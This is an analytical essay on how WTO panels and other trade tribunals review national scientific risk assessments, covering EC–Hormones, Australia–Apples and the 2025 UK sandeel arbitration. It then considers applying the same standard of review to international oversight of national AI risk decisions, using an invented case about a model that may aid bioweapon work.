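# How far WTO panels defer to national scientific risk assessments, and whether the same test could serve international review of AI risk

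## What a WTO panel may review, and the first answer in EC–Hormones (1995–1998)

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main treaties on international trade, and its member governments can bring legal complaints against one another under them. In some disputes, one government has banned a product it considers dangerous, and another, whose farmers or firms export it, argues that the alleged danger is an excuse to protect local producers. A panel of three people, usually with a background in trade law or trade policy, decides the case. They are not scientists, but they have to look at the science to reach a decision. Lawyers call the rule that sets how closely they may look the standard of review. An international body that reviewed national decisions on whether an AI model is safe enough to release or import would need a similar rule, and WTO panels have applied theirs in disputes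 for almost thirty years.

WTO staff wrote in a 1998 introduction, reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues' *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (2025), that a health restriction with no real health purpose is a very effective trade barrier and that its technical complexity makes it hard to challenge. Governments expected the temptation to use such restrictions to grow as they cut their other trade barriers. In response, they wrote the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement), which took effect on 1 January 1995 and covers measures against food-borne risks, pests and diseases.

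### How a dispute runs

A dispute begins with consultations. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (the DSU), a complaining government that gets no settlement within 60 days can ask for a panel. The Dispute Settlement Body, on which all WTO members sit, must then set one up unless it decides by consensus not to. The complainant can prevent that consensus by objecting, so the defending country cannot block the case.

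A panel normally has three members, and citizens of the disputing countries cannot serve unless the parties agree otherwise. The DSU describes qualified panellists as people with trade backgrounds, such as former panellists and advocates, senior trade officials, and academics who teach or publish on trade law or policy. It does not list scientific training. The SPS Agreement compensates for this by directing panels to seek advice from outside experts, chosen in consultation with the parties.

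The panel finds the facts and applies the treaty. The losing side could then appeal, on points of law only, to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal that has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A country that loses should withdraw its measure. If it does not, the winner may, as a last resort, get permission to suspend trade concessions, which in practice means raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

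One clause of the DSU, Article 11, governs how a panel treats evidence. Under it, a panel should give the whole dispute "an objective assessment", and this covers the facts as well as the law. The clause does not specify how much weight a panel should give to a government's own findings of fact, and most of the argument since 1998 has been about that question.

### What the SPS Agreement demands of a health measure

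Six provisions do most of the work in these disputes.

- Under Article 2.2, a country may apply a health measure only as far as health requires. The measure must rest on scientific principles, and the country may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence".
- Article 3.3 permits a country to aim for more protection than an international standard provides, if it has a scientific justification or has chosen its level of protection in line with Article 5.
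- Article 5.1 contains the central duty. Countries must base their measures on an assessment, "as appropriate to the circumstances", of the risks to life or health.
- Article 5.2 lists what the assessors must take into account. Scientific evidence comes first, but production methods, inspection and testing methods, and environmental conditions are there too.
- Under Article 5.7, a country facing insufficient evidence may adopt a provisional measure on the information it has. It must then look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time.
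- Annex A(4) defines risk assessment, in two versions. For pests and diseases, assessors evaluate the likelihood of entry or spread and the consequences. For substances in food, they evaluate "the potential for adverse effects" on health.

A government that restricts a food decides how much risk to tolerate and whether a particular product carries a particular risk. Under WTO law, a panel can review the second decision but not the first. Annex A(5) defines the appropriate level of protection as whatever level the country itself deems appropriate, and the WTO's Appellate Body, in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), called the choice of that level an "autonomous right". So a government may refuse any added cancer risk from meat, and a panel may not find that refusal excessive, but it may ask whether the government's evidence shows that the meat adds any risk.

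The division is not clear-cut, because a country with zero tolerance needs only a tiny risk to justify a ban, so its whole case can depend on whether it has shown a risk at all. The Appellate Body described the duty to assess risk under Article 5.1 as a "countervailing factor" to the freedom to choose a level of protection.

### The hormone ban

Ranchers give growth hormones to cattle to make them gain weight faster. The case concerned six of these hormones. Three occur naturally (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three are synthetic (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). In 1981 the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, restricted such substances in livestock but let member states keep permitting five of the six for growth promotion until a detailed study was complete. A 1988 directive ended that exception and barred imports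 of treated meat. The prohibition applied to European farmers as well as foreign ones. In the United States and Canada, about 70% of beef came from treated cattle, according to figures presented to the Appellate Body.

The dispute began before the WTO existed, and the United States imposed 100% tariffs on selected European foods from 1989 to 1996 (Congressional Research Service, 2012). Once the SPS Agreement was in force, the United States could challenge the ban on scientific grounds, and existing standards helped its case. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food-standards body, had adopted standards for five of the hormones (all but MGA) under which treated meat was acceptable if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

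The United States got its panel in May 1996 and Canada in October, and the same three people served on both. They consulted scientific experts individually instead of convening a formal expert group. The WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997), the report on the US complaint, ruled against Europe on every ground it decided. It found that Europe had not based the ban on a risk assessment, had drawn arbitrary distinctions between the levels of protection it chose for different substances, and had departed from international standards without justification. The report on Canada's complaint reached the same conclusions, and Europe appealed.

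### Neither a fresh decision nor total deference

Europe's lawyers told the Appellate Body that the panel had substituted its own view of the science for Europe's. They described two ways to review a national decision. In de novo review, the reviewing body decides the question afresh and may disagree with the national authority on anything. Under deference, it does not redo the investigation and checks only whether the authority followed the required procedure. Europe wanted deference, in the form of a "deferential reasonableness standard" for all highly complex factual questions, including the health risks of contaminants.

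It could cite a rule of this kind in Article 17.6(i) of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, which deals with duties on unfairly cheap imports. Under that rule, if national officials established the facts properly and evaluated them without bias, their evaluation stands, even if the panel would have reached a different conclusion.

The Appellate Body refused to borrow the anti-dumping rule. The SPS Agreement contains no standard of review, and the anti-dumping rule applies only to disputes under the Anti-Dumping Agreement. The ministers who concluded the WTO treaties had scheduled a later review of whether that rule was "capable of general application", which would hardly have been necessary if it already applied everywhere. There was also a constitutional reason. A standard of review reflects the division between the powers that governments gave to the WTO and the powers they kept, and judges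 who invented a standard without a basis in the treaty might shift that division without authority to do so.

That left Article 11 of the DSU. The Appellate Body held that the standard for fact-finding is an objective assessment of the facts, which is "neither de novo review as such, nor 'total deference'". It reasoned that panels are "poorly suited" to redo a national investigation, and that a panel that simply accepted the national findings would not be assessing the facts objectively.

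The standard rules out both de novo review and total deference, but gives panels very little guidance on anything in between. A panel that questions every inference in a toxicology report and a panel that checks only for obvious gaps could both describe their work as objective assessment.

The Appellate Body was far more precise about its own review of panels. It left the weighing of evidence to them and held that a panel fails in its duty only through something like deliberate disregard or wilful distortion, an "egregious error that calls into question the good faith of a panel". The Appellate Body acknowledged that the hormones panel had misread one of its own experts on a central point, but let the panel's findings stand because the mistake was honest. It therefore gave panels a generous margin in reading the science, but promised no comparable margin to governments, whose scientists presumably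 know more about it.

### What the evidence must do for the measure

The more durable part of the ruling concerns the link between a risk assessment and the measure based on it. The panel had compared the scientific conclusions implicit in the ban with those in the studies and found that they did not conform. The Appellate Body thought this comparison useful but too strict as a test. It held that the results of the assessment must "sufficiently warrant" the measure, meaning "reasonably support" it, and that there must be a rational relationship between the two.

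A country may therefore rely on a risk assessment by another government or an international organisation instead of carrying out its own. It does not have to prove, as the panel had required, that its officials considered the studies when they legislated, because the test is whether the science supports the measure now. The risk does not have to reach any minimum size. The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's view that risk assessment covers only what laboratories can measure. The relevant risk is the one "in the real world where people live and work and die", which can include the risk that farmers misuse a drug and inspectors fail to notice.

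The ruling also protects governments that side with a scientific minority. A risk assessment need not reach a single "monolithic" conclusion and may set out dissenting opinions beside the mainstream one. The Appellate Body observed that responsible governments usually follow the mainstream but may also act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources". Doing so does not by itself break the rational relationship, "especially where the risk involved is life-threatening" and seems imminent. This matters in any field where experts disagree about serious harm, because a reviewer who always sided with the majority would in effect forbid early action.

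However, the evidence has to address the particular risk at stake. For the hormones, it had to address whether residues in meat from cattle treated for growth promotion could cause cancer or damage genes. General studies showing that a hormone can cause cancer are relevant but not enough.

Europe also won a point on the burden of proof. The panel had required Europe to justify itself from the start. The Appellate Body held that the complaining country must first present a prima facie case, meaning evidence and argument that would win if nobody answered it. This did not change the outcome, because the Appellate Body read the record as showing that the United States and Canada had presented such a case.

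### Why Europe still lost

Europe relied on only three reports that dealt specifically with growth promotion, one from 1982 by European scientific committees and two from 1988 and 1989 by the expert committee that advises Codex. These went against Europe's position, concluding that five of the hormones were safe if farmers followed good practice. The evidence of danger came mainly from 1987 monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer and from articles and opinions by individual scientists. These sources showed a general cancer risk from the hormones but did not address residues in meat.

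Dr Lucier, an expert whom the panel had consulted, gave an estimate at a joint meeting in February 1997 that seemed to fill the gap. He said that of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases were related to oestrogens from all outside sources, including eggs, plants and ordinary meat, and one case would come from eating meat with oestrogen added as a growth promoter, used as prescribed. The panel misread this estimate, taking the one-in-a-million risk to come from all the oestrogen in treated meat, when Lucier had meant only the small part that ranchers add.

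The Appellate Body did not dismiss a risk of one in a million as too small to count. It calculated in a footnote that, on this estimate, up to 371 of the 371 million people then living in the European Union would get cancer. (The figure looks about twice as high as it should be, since Lucier was speaking of women and the 371 million includes men.) The Appellate Body discounted the estimate because Lucier did not present it as the result of studies, by him or under his supervision, that focused on hormone residues in meat. It held that a single divergent opinion of that kind was "not reasonably sufficient" to overturn the contrary conclusions of studies that had focused on those residues.

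This is slightly at odds with the protection for minority views that the Appellate Body had announced four paragraphs earlier. The two passages can be reconciled, because the earlier one refers to qualified scientists "who have investigated the particular issue at hand". A dissenter therefore needs research on the question as well as credentials. That requirement is sensible, since otherwise any government could defend any ban by finding one respectable scientist who was worried. But it also makes very small risks harder to prove. No survey of real consumers could detect one extra cancer among 110,000, so the evidence has to come from calculation. A documented calculation for residues in treated meat would presumably have put Europe in a much stronger position than a remark at a meeting.

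The other two parts of Europe's case failed because no risk assessment supported them. There was almost no evidence on MGA. Europe argued by analogy from progesterone, whose action MGA mimics, but no study before the panel showed how closely the two are related or what MGA residues do to people. The United States and Canada had assessments but declined to submit them, saying the material was proprietary. The Appellate Body accepted this, even though it meant Europe bore the consequences of a gap in the evidence that the other two could have filled.

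The risk of misuse could have been Europe's strongest argument. The studies found the hormones safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice, so without it they might not be, and the Appellate Body had just ruled that assessors may consider this. But Europe had pointed to the condition without evaluating what would happen if farmers ignored it. A European Parliament inquiry had looked at the problem in the 1980s, but nobody gave the panel its underlying evidence. One paper from a 1995 conference offered a theoretical framework but did not investigate actual abuse in the exporting countries or at Europe's borders. The European Commission's trade department later gave much the same explanation for the defeat, saying that the assessments were not specific enough (EU DG External Trade, 2008).

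Europe also argued that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act before the science is certain, was a general rule of international law that should guide how the whole agreement was read. The Appellate Body declined to decide whether such a rule exists. It said panels should remember that responsible governments act with caution where harm may be irreversible, but that the principle does not override Article 5.1. The agreement does allow governments to act on incomplete evidence under Article 5.7, but Europe had expressly told the panel that it was not relying on that provision.

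Europe won on the charge that exporters cared about most, that its ban was a disguised restriction on trade. The panel had upheld this charge, partly because Europe allowed carbadox, a piglet feed additive and known carcinogen. The Appellate Body agreed that Europe could not justify treating carbadox differently from the hormones it banned. But it reversed the panel's finding, citing the "depth and extent of the anxieties" among European consumers and the scandals over black-market veterinary drugs. Although the ban was sincere, it was still unlawful because Europe's evidence was not good enough.

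### The price of keeping the ban

The Dispute Settlement Body adopted the rulings on 13 February 1998, according to Lacarte-Muró's *European Communities* (1998), the arbitration over how long Europe had to comply. Europe did not lift the ban. In May 1999 the United States asked for permission to retaliate against US$202 million of European trade a year, and Europe replied that the ban cost American exporters US$53.3 million at most, according to the WTO arbitrators' decision in *European Communities* (1999). In the parallel WTO arbitration, Canada asked for CAN$75 million, while Europe put the figure at about CAN$3.5 million.

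The arbitrators, who were the original three panellists, set the American figure at US$116.8 million, and the United States imposed 100% duties on European goods of that value, as the US trade representative's office (USTR) records in *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*. Canada's figure was CAN$11.3 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*. Both figures were based on lost exports and did not depend on how weak the science was. A government willing to accept the tariffs could keep its ban, and Europe did so while it commissioned new studies of the hormones.

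## How the 2008 test has been applied since, inside and outside the WTO (2010–2026)

The hormone dispute returned to the Appellate Body in 2008, after Europe argued that its new studies justified the ban and that the United States and Canada should lift their tariffs. The Appellate Body left open whether the ban was now lawful. But in *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute* (2008), it told panels to review a risk assessment without deciding whether it is correct or carrying out one of their own. Its test has four steps. A panel identifies the science the government relied on, checks that this science counts as legitimate in its field, checks that the government reasoned from it objectively and coherently, and decides whether the results sufficiently warrant the measure. A 2010 dispute over apples showed how much discretion the check on reasoning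 gives a panel.

### Apples from New Zealand

Australia had banned New Zealand apples for ninety years (Lewis, 2011, *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*). New Zealand asked for access in January 1999, and Australian officials finished their risk analysis in November 2006. They agreed to admit the apples only under conditions meant to keep out three pests. New Zealand thought the conditions excessive and complained to the WTO. The WTO Appellate Body's *Australia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples from New Zealand* (2010) deals with two of the pests, fire blight (a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees) and the apple leafcurling midge (a small fly).

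The Australian analysts broke the fire blight risk into stages. Eight steps covered importing the apples, starting in the orchard. Later stages covered the chance that an infected apple would end up near a susceptible plant, that the bacterium would reach the plant, and that the disease would take hold and spread. The analysts gave each stage a probability, and a computer program combined these into an annual figure, which they translated into the words "very low". They rated the damage from an outbreak "high". On their scoring table, a very low probability of high damage made a "low" risk, and Australia accepts only "very low" risks. A somewhat smaller probability could therefore have removed the case for restrictions.

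The panel consulted seven experts. It found that the evidence did not sufficiently support Australia's estimates for four of the eight import steps, including the assumption that the bacterium is always present in the orchards the apples come from. It also found that New Zealand had not made its case on two other steps.

Australia replied that the panel had looked too closely. It argued that only the final conclusion had to be objective and coherent, while the intermediate estimates only had to fall within a range that the scientific community could consider legitimate. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that a panel should check published studies only for legitimacy but may examine every step of the assessors' reasoning from those studies. Limiting review to the final conclusion would also have left a panel with almost nothing to examine, because Australia's analysts had offered no separate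 justification for their overall figure.

The same scrutiny applies to expert judgement. Australia's analysts had used their own judgement where they saw scientific uncertainty, sometimes even though evidence was available. The Appellate Body did not object to this, but it held that assessors must explain how they reached each judgement and connect it to whatever evidence exists. If Australia had found the evidence insufficient for a full assessment, it could have taken a provisional measure under Article 5.7. By carrying out a full assessment, with numbers, it implied that the evidence was sufficient.

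### What "negligible" meant

The panel's most instructive finding concerned the probability Australia assigned to "negligible" events. "Negligible" was the lowest of six bands on its likelihood scale. It covered events that "would almost certainly not occur" and gave them a probability between zero and one in a million. The analysts used this band for the chance that fire blight would pass from an individual apple to a susceptible plant. They treated every value in the band as equally likely, so the average was the midpoint, or one in two million.

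Australia expected about 150 million apples a year, so even that small probability implies 75 transfers a year of a kind that was supposed to be almost certain not to occur. Australia's full model implied fewer, because an apple has to carry the bacterium before it can pass it on. If Australia's overall importation figure of 3.9% is read as the share of apples that carry it, about 5.9 million infected apples would arrive each year and cause about three transfers, before the remaining stages reduce the number further.

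New Zealand redid the calculation with the assumed top of the band lowered a hundredfold, to one in 100 million, and nothing else changed. The predicted frequency of outbreaks also fell about a hundredfold, from once every 22 years to once every 2,220 years.

The panel also objected to treating all values in the band as equally likely. One of its experts suggested a triangular distribution, which gives some values more weight than others. The band's maximum was the main problem, however, because changing the distribution could have lowered the estimate by a third at most. The average would have fallen from half the maximum to no less than a third of it.

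Australia argued that any match between a word and a range of numbers is arbitrary, and that it had used this band at only two points in the fire blight analysis. The Appellate Body answered that when a method turns words into numbers and back, the match has to be objectively justified, or the result will be distorted. It agreed with the panel that the flaws in the method, particularly this one, were enough on their own to make the measures unlawful.

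This part of the case supports the 2008 test, because the panel needed very little plant pathology to find the mistake. It compared Australia's number with Australia's own definition of the word, and multiplying that number by the volume of trade was enough to show the consequences.

Other findings came closer to second-guessing the science. The panel concluded, for instance, that Australia had tended to overstate the damage the pests would do. Yet two of the panel's experts had accepted that the consequences of fire blight could be classed as "high", as Australia had done. The midge expert, Dr Cross, thought some individual scores were too severe, but would have kept Australia's overall rating of "low" and called the conclusion "objective and credible". Australia complained that the panel had left this testimony out of its reasoning. The Appellate Body replied that the panel's job was to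 test whether the conclusions were coherent, not whether they were correct, and that Cross had also criticised Australia for not working out where in the country the midge could survive. But it conceded that the panel should have explained its reasoning better.

So an assessment can fail even if independent experts largely agree with its conclusion, because a right answer reached by bad reasoning gives no assurance that the next one will be right. Reviewing the reasoning can therefore be as demanding as reviewing the science, especially when the assessors have set out dozens of separate estimates for a panel to question. Australia wanted the panel to ask whether each flaw was serious enough to undermine confidence in the whole assessment, but the Appellate Body held that a panel may instead consider the flaws' combined effect.

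Panels have even less reason to defer to a government when they consider alternative measures. Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement forbids a measure if another one is reasonably available, restricts trade significantly less and still achieves the protection the country has chosen. In *Australia – Apples* (2010), New Zealand proposed limiting imports to mature apples without symptoms as an alternative to Australia's measures. The panel was wary of conducting a de novo review of this proposal, but the Appellate Body called its caution "misplaced", in a passage quoted by a blog post on the ruling. Such caution belongs to the review of a government's risk assessment under Article 5.1, whereas the panel must decide for itself whether an alternative would work.

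Australia lost, and by September 2011 it had ended the ban.

### Should uncertainty earn more deference?

*Commentary on the Appellate Body Report in Australia–Apples (DS367)* (Schropp, 2012) described Australia's assessment as "riddled with scientific uncertainty" and treated the case as a problem of how to review decisions that governments make without knowing the facts. Australia argued that the words "as appropriate to the circumstances" in Article 5.1 give assessors more freedom when evidence is scarce. The Appellate Body held that uncertainty does not lower the standard. It accepted that the phrase allows for difficulties of method, but not that it excuses assessors from using the available evidence.

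Peel (2012), in *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)*, thought this too uniform. She argued that the Appellate Body had never given a strong principled reason for its standard of review, and that panels should adjust it to the kind of risk in front of them. She drew on social science about the limits of risk assessment. Analysts can put defensible numbers on a familiar hazard with a long record, but this is harder when nobody knows how a hazard behaves or when experts disagree about which harms to count. A panel that demands the same chain of evidence in both cases is in effect harder on governments that face the less familiar risk.

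The main difficulty with Peel's proposal is that the panel has to decide which kind of risk a case involves. A government defending a weak assessment will say that the science is deeply uncertain, and ruling on that claim draws the panel back into the scientific argument it was supposed to avoid. Article 5.7 already covers some cases of uncertainty, but under the Appellate Body's reading, a government can use it only if the evidence does not allow an adequate risk assessment at all. Peel's argument is strongest for governments that have enough evidence for an assessment, but only for one full of judgement calls, because they have to defend every call under the ordinary standard.

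### The sandeel closure

In 2025 a tribunal outside the WTO faced a similar task. The United Kingdom had closed its North Sea waters to fishing for sandeels, small fish that seabirds, seals and larger fish eat and that Danish factories turn into fishmeal and oil. England and Scotland were closed by separate decisions. British officials estimated that European Union boats earned £41.2 million a year from the fishery. The EU challenged the closure under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed its relations with the UK since Brexit. The treaty obliges each side to base its fishing measures on the "best available scientific advice". Three arbitrators decided the case in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025), issued on 28 April.

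The tribunal did not adopt the WTO case law on Article 11 of the WTO's DSU, though it could easily have done so. Article 742, the treaty's clause on how a tribunal should treat evidence, repeats Article 11 almost word for word, and one of the arbitrators, David Unterhalter, had served on the Appellate Body. But the tribunal's general passage on the standard of review is two paragraphs long, quotes Article 742 and cites no WTO report. The tribunal also saw no need for the WTO's rule on when the burden of proof shifts, and did not find WTO case law "particularly helpful" on proportionality.

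Its approach to the science is nevertheless very close to the 2008 test. Both sides agreed that a measure needs a "rational or objective relationship" to the advice behind it, a phrase the Appellate Body had used for years. The tribunal held that it could not give its own scientific advice or speculate about how it would have obtained such advice. It could check whether the advice behind the measure qualified as scientific, meaning objective, transparent, based on evidence and methodologically rigorous.

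The tribunal read "best available" as a comparison with the advice that existed or that a government could reasonably have obtained at the time, so the requirement may not be stricter than the WTO's. A complainant can win without building a rival model, either by pointing to better advice or by showing that the advice used is "irredeemably flawed".

The EU's challenge focused on a computer model of the North Sea food web. Two scientists had developed it over six years and published it in 2007. A working group of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), the main scientific adviser on these fisheries, approved an updated version in 2015. Three British advisory bodies then added newer data and simulated an end to sandeel fishing in UK waters. They predicted that the total mass of seabirds would rise by 7% in about ten years.

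This figure depended on the share of the North Sea catch that came from UK waters, which they put at 58%, the average for 2003 to 2020. The EU pointed out that they had left Norwegian boats out of the total. It said the share was 39% with Norway included, so the model exaggerated what a closure would achieve. The UK replied that nobody had published where the Norwegian boats caught their fish. Using what it took to be the EU's method, the UK got 41%, and only if it assumed that Norwegian boats caught all their fish outside UK waters.

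The tribunal could not work out how either side had arrived at its lower figure. It also could not see why the British advisers had not used ICES data that included Norway, and said the omission raised questions about their rigour. But the advisers had published results for the average share, a low share of 38% and a high share of 73%. At 38%, the predicted gain in seabirds was 4% instead of 7%. The tribunal concluded that the model probably overestimated the benefit, but the error was not serious enough to disqualify the advice.

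The EU's other criticisms fared no better:

- **Age of the fish.** The model treated all sandeels alike, although there was evidence that kittiwakes (small gulls) and fishing boats often take fish of different ages. The tribunal found that data in a form the model could use were not reasonably obtainable.
- **Types of seabird.** The advisers had combined diving and surface-feeding birds in their results, even though the model kept them apart. The tribunal found this hard to understand, but it did not change the total.
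- **Location.** The model spread predators evenly across the North Sea. An add-on that could have placed them more realistically had existed since 2013, but the EU did not show that the data to run it were available.
- **Future fishing.** The simulation assumed constant fishing pressure until 2100, and the EU did not prove that this was wrong.

The tribunal observed that it is "always possible to highlight flaws in ecosystem models" and did not want to discourage governments from using them alongside other evidence. It found that the advice supported both the English and the Scottish closures, and dismissed the EU's claim about the science.

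The British model thus survived review despite an admitted overestimate, while the Australian analysis did not. One reason is that the disputed catch share changed the seabird forecast by less than a factor of two, whereas New Zealand's correction changed the fire blight forecast by a factor of 100. Another is that Australia needed its risk estimate to exceed a fixed threshold, so an overestimate could decide the outcome. The UK had no threshold to meet, and a 4% gain supported the same conclusion as a 7% gain. It also helped that the British advisers had published the low scenario themselves.

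The burden of proof probably mattered as well. The apples panel had seven experts to help it understand the assessment, while the sandeel tribunal worked from the two governments' documents and arguments. On several points the tribunal said it lacked the information to judge, and the EU lost those points because, as the complainant, it bore the burden of proof. A tribunal with less scientific help is likely to defer more in practice, whatever standard it announces.

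### Where the English closure failed

The EU did better with its argument about proportionality. Under the treaty, a government choosing a fishing measure must "have regard to" the principle of applying proportionate measures. The UK said that a tribunal should do little more than confirm that ministers had properly considered the question. The tribunal required more than that, but refused to "stand in the shoes" of the minister and redo the balancing. It would check whether the minister had failed to consider something weighty enough to distort the result.

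The tribunal found a fault in the decision on English waters. When the UK left the EU, the two sides agreed to give each other's boats full access to their waters until 30 June 2026, to give fishing communities a period of stability. British ministers had considered what the closure would cost European boats and factories. But the decision documents never mentioned the transition period, and contained little about access beyond an assurance that the closure did not breach the treaty. The tribunal held that the EU's rights during those years were too important to leave out of the balance, and that nobody had properly weighed them or considered the effect of delaying the closure.

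The tribunal ruled against the English decision because of an omission, not because the closure's costs exceeded its benefits. It said explicitly that a measure can be proportionate even when they do, partly because no common unit exists for comparing seabirds with fishing revenue. The arbitrators could find the omission by reading the file, but they were much less confident when they had to judge whether 58% was the right number.

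### Who can apply the test now

WTO panels can still review risk assessments, but the Appellate Body is not functioning, so a government that loses before a panel can stop the report from becoming binding by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. In 2020 the European Union, Canada, China, Australia, New Zealand and others agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead, but the United States did not join. Australia and New Zealand could therefore take another apple dispute through a full appeal, while the European Union and the United States would need a separate agreement to do the same with another hormones dispute.

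As a result, tribunals under other treaties decide more of these disputes. In December 2024, for example, a panel under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada ruled that Mexico's restrictions on genetically engineered corn were not based on a proper risk assessment. No common court of appeal reviews these tribunals' rulings, so each can interpret "objective assessment" differently.

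## Using the test for international review of national AI risk decisions

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for applying the WTO's standard of review to national decisions about AI risk. A few authors have come close, either by recommending the SPS Agreement as a model for AI rules or by designing an international body to check on national regulators.

### What authors have proposed

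The closest proposal is a paragraph in a Brookings Institution report, *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (Meltzer, 2023), which takes the SPS Agreement "as a guide" for new trade agreements. Governments would promise to base AI regulation on a risk assessment, to specify which risks they were assessing, and to explain any rule stricter than their chosen level of risk tolerance required. They would remain free to choose that level, as they are with food. Meltzer does not say who would check the assessments or how closely.

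Meltzer did not expect the WTO to host such rules, because competition over AI between the major powers would keep such a broad body from making progress. Meltzer preferred free trade agreements, digital economy agreements and smaller forums such as the G7. The SPS Agreement deals with food, pests and diseases, so it would not normally cover a decision to block an AI model. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers product regulations more generally, and its committee already discusses AI rules (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024, *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*). But that agreement applies only to goods, and companies often sell AI as an online service. Anyone who wanted to use the 2008 test for AI would therefore have to write it into a new agreement.

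*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most developed plan for checking national regulators. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or models, for meeting minimum standards of oversight. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. National regulators would still regulate companies. The organisation would judge a country's whole system of oversight, whereas a WTO panel judges a particular measure against the evidence for it.

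Other proposals give international bodies a different role. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommended a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause their development. The institutes would make the risk decisions themselves. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) described a lighter option, in which governments assess the risks and the United Nations collates their reports and sends follow-up questions, as the World Health Organization does for epidemic risks. Under this option, nobody would rule on whether a government's answers were good enough.

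The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) said AI governance could learn from WTO dispute settlement, but warned that it "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". Much of the literature on an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is similarly cautious, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and noted that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an AI agency. Review of national decisions would be less demanding for governments than an inspectorate, since testing would stay at the national level and governments would only have to defend the results.

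### The European Union's procedure

The EU already has a way to review one government's finding that an AI system is dangerous. Under *Article 81* of the EU AI Act, a national authority that restricts a system notifies the European Commission, and authorities in other member states have three months to object. The Commission can also step in if it thinks the restriction breaches EU law. If either happens, the Commission consults the authority and the company, then decides within six months of the notification whether the restriction is "justified". For practices that the Act bans, the deadlines are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

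If the Commission upholds the restriction, every member state must take appropriate action against the system; otherwise, the country that imposed the restriction must withdraw it. The WTO has no comparable way to extend a ruling to other countries. When Europe lost the hormones dispute, no other country had to admit treated beef, nor would any have had to ban it if Europe had won.

Article 81 contains no standard of review. A "justified" national measure could be one the Commission agrees with, or only one the national authority had reasonable grounds to take. The Commission will probably tend to decide the question afresh, because its decision binds the whole EU and it applies the same law as the national authorities. A tribunal set up by rival powers would have no such shared law to apply and no comparable authority to bind them.

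The procedure has had little time to develop because it started only on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 81*). Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus had taken effect six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until those dates, national authorities have fewer rules to enforce and so make fewer findings that could be contested. The Commission also supervises general-purpose models directly, under a separate part of the Act, so disputes over them would probably take a different route.

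### A hypothetical case

Suppose two countries, State A and State B, have signed an AI agreement containing the 2008 test. A company in State B releases a model. State A's evaluators find that it gives serious help to people trying to make biological weapons, and State A blocks it. State B's evaluators disagree, and State B files a complaint. The countries, the agreement and all the numbers in this case are invented.

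State A's main evidence is a randomised trial in which 60 volunteers without laboratory training attempt harmless tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of making a weapon. Nine of the 30 who use the model succeed, compared with three of the 30 who use ordinary internet search. In State B's smaller version of the trial, four of 20 succeed with the model and two of 20 without it.

The reviewers begin by identifying the science State A relied on. With hormones this was fairly easy, because oestradiol is the same substance in every study. But a developer can change an AI model after the evaluators have finished, so State A has to record which version they tested, what tools it could use, and whether its safeguards were on. A test with the safeguards removed is relevant if users can remove them too. If State A ran only that test and then blocked a version whose safeguards are hard to remove,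 its evidence does not address the particular risk, which was also the problem with Europe's evidence in the hormones dispute.

Next, the reviewers check whether the work counts as legitimate science. They would need the trial protocol, the scoring rules, the evaluators' qualifications, and proof that the evaluators set the criteria for success before seeing the results. High scores on a biology quiz would not be enough, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues reported the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti gave a randomised trial as an example of more persuasive evidence.

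The check on reasoning requires some statistics but very little biology. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as wide as State A's in about one trial in ten. State A can reasonably say that its trial suggests danger, but it would go beyond the evidence if it reported that the trial proved the model triples a novice's chances. State A must also explain why it set the threshold for "serious help" where it did, just as Australia had to justify the numbers it attached to "negligible".

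State B's reasoning is no better. A trial with 20 people in each group would usually miss a real doubling of the success rate, so the lack of a clear effect does not show that the model is harmless. Together, the two trials had 13 successes out of 50 with the model and five out of 50 without it, and chance would produce a gap that wide only about one time in fifteen. This combined result is stronger evidence than either government had, but reviewers who relied on it would be making their own risk assessment, which the 2008 test forbids.

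Finally, the results have to sufficiently warrant the block. State A may choose a very low tolerance for this risk, so it does not need to show that an attack is likely, but it does need some evidence linking success at the stand-in tasks to making real weapons, where other obstacles may remain. It should also explain what the block achieves if people in State A can download the same model from abroad. State B may propose a filter on biology questions as a milder alternative. If the agreement copies Article 5.6 and the apples ruling, the reviewers would then have to decide for themselves whether the filter works, which could mean commissioning their own tests.

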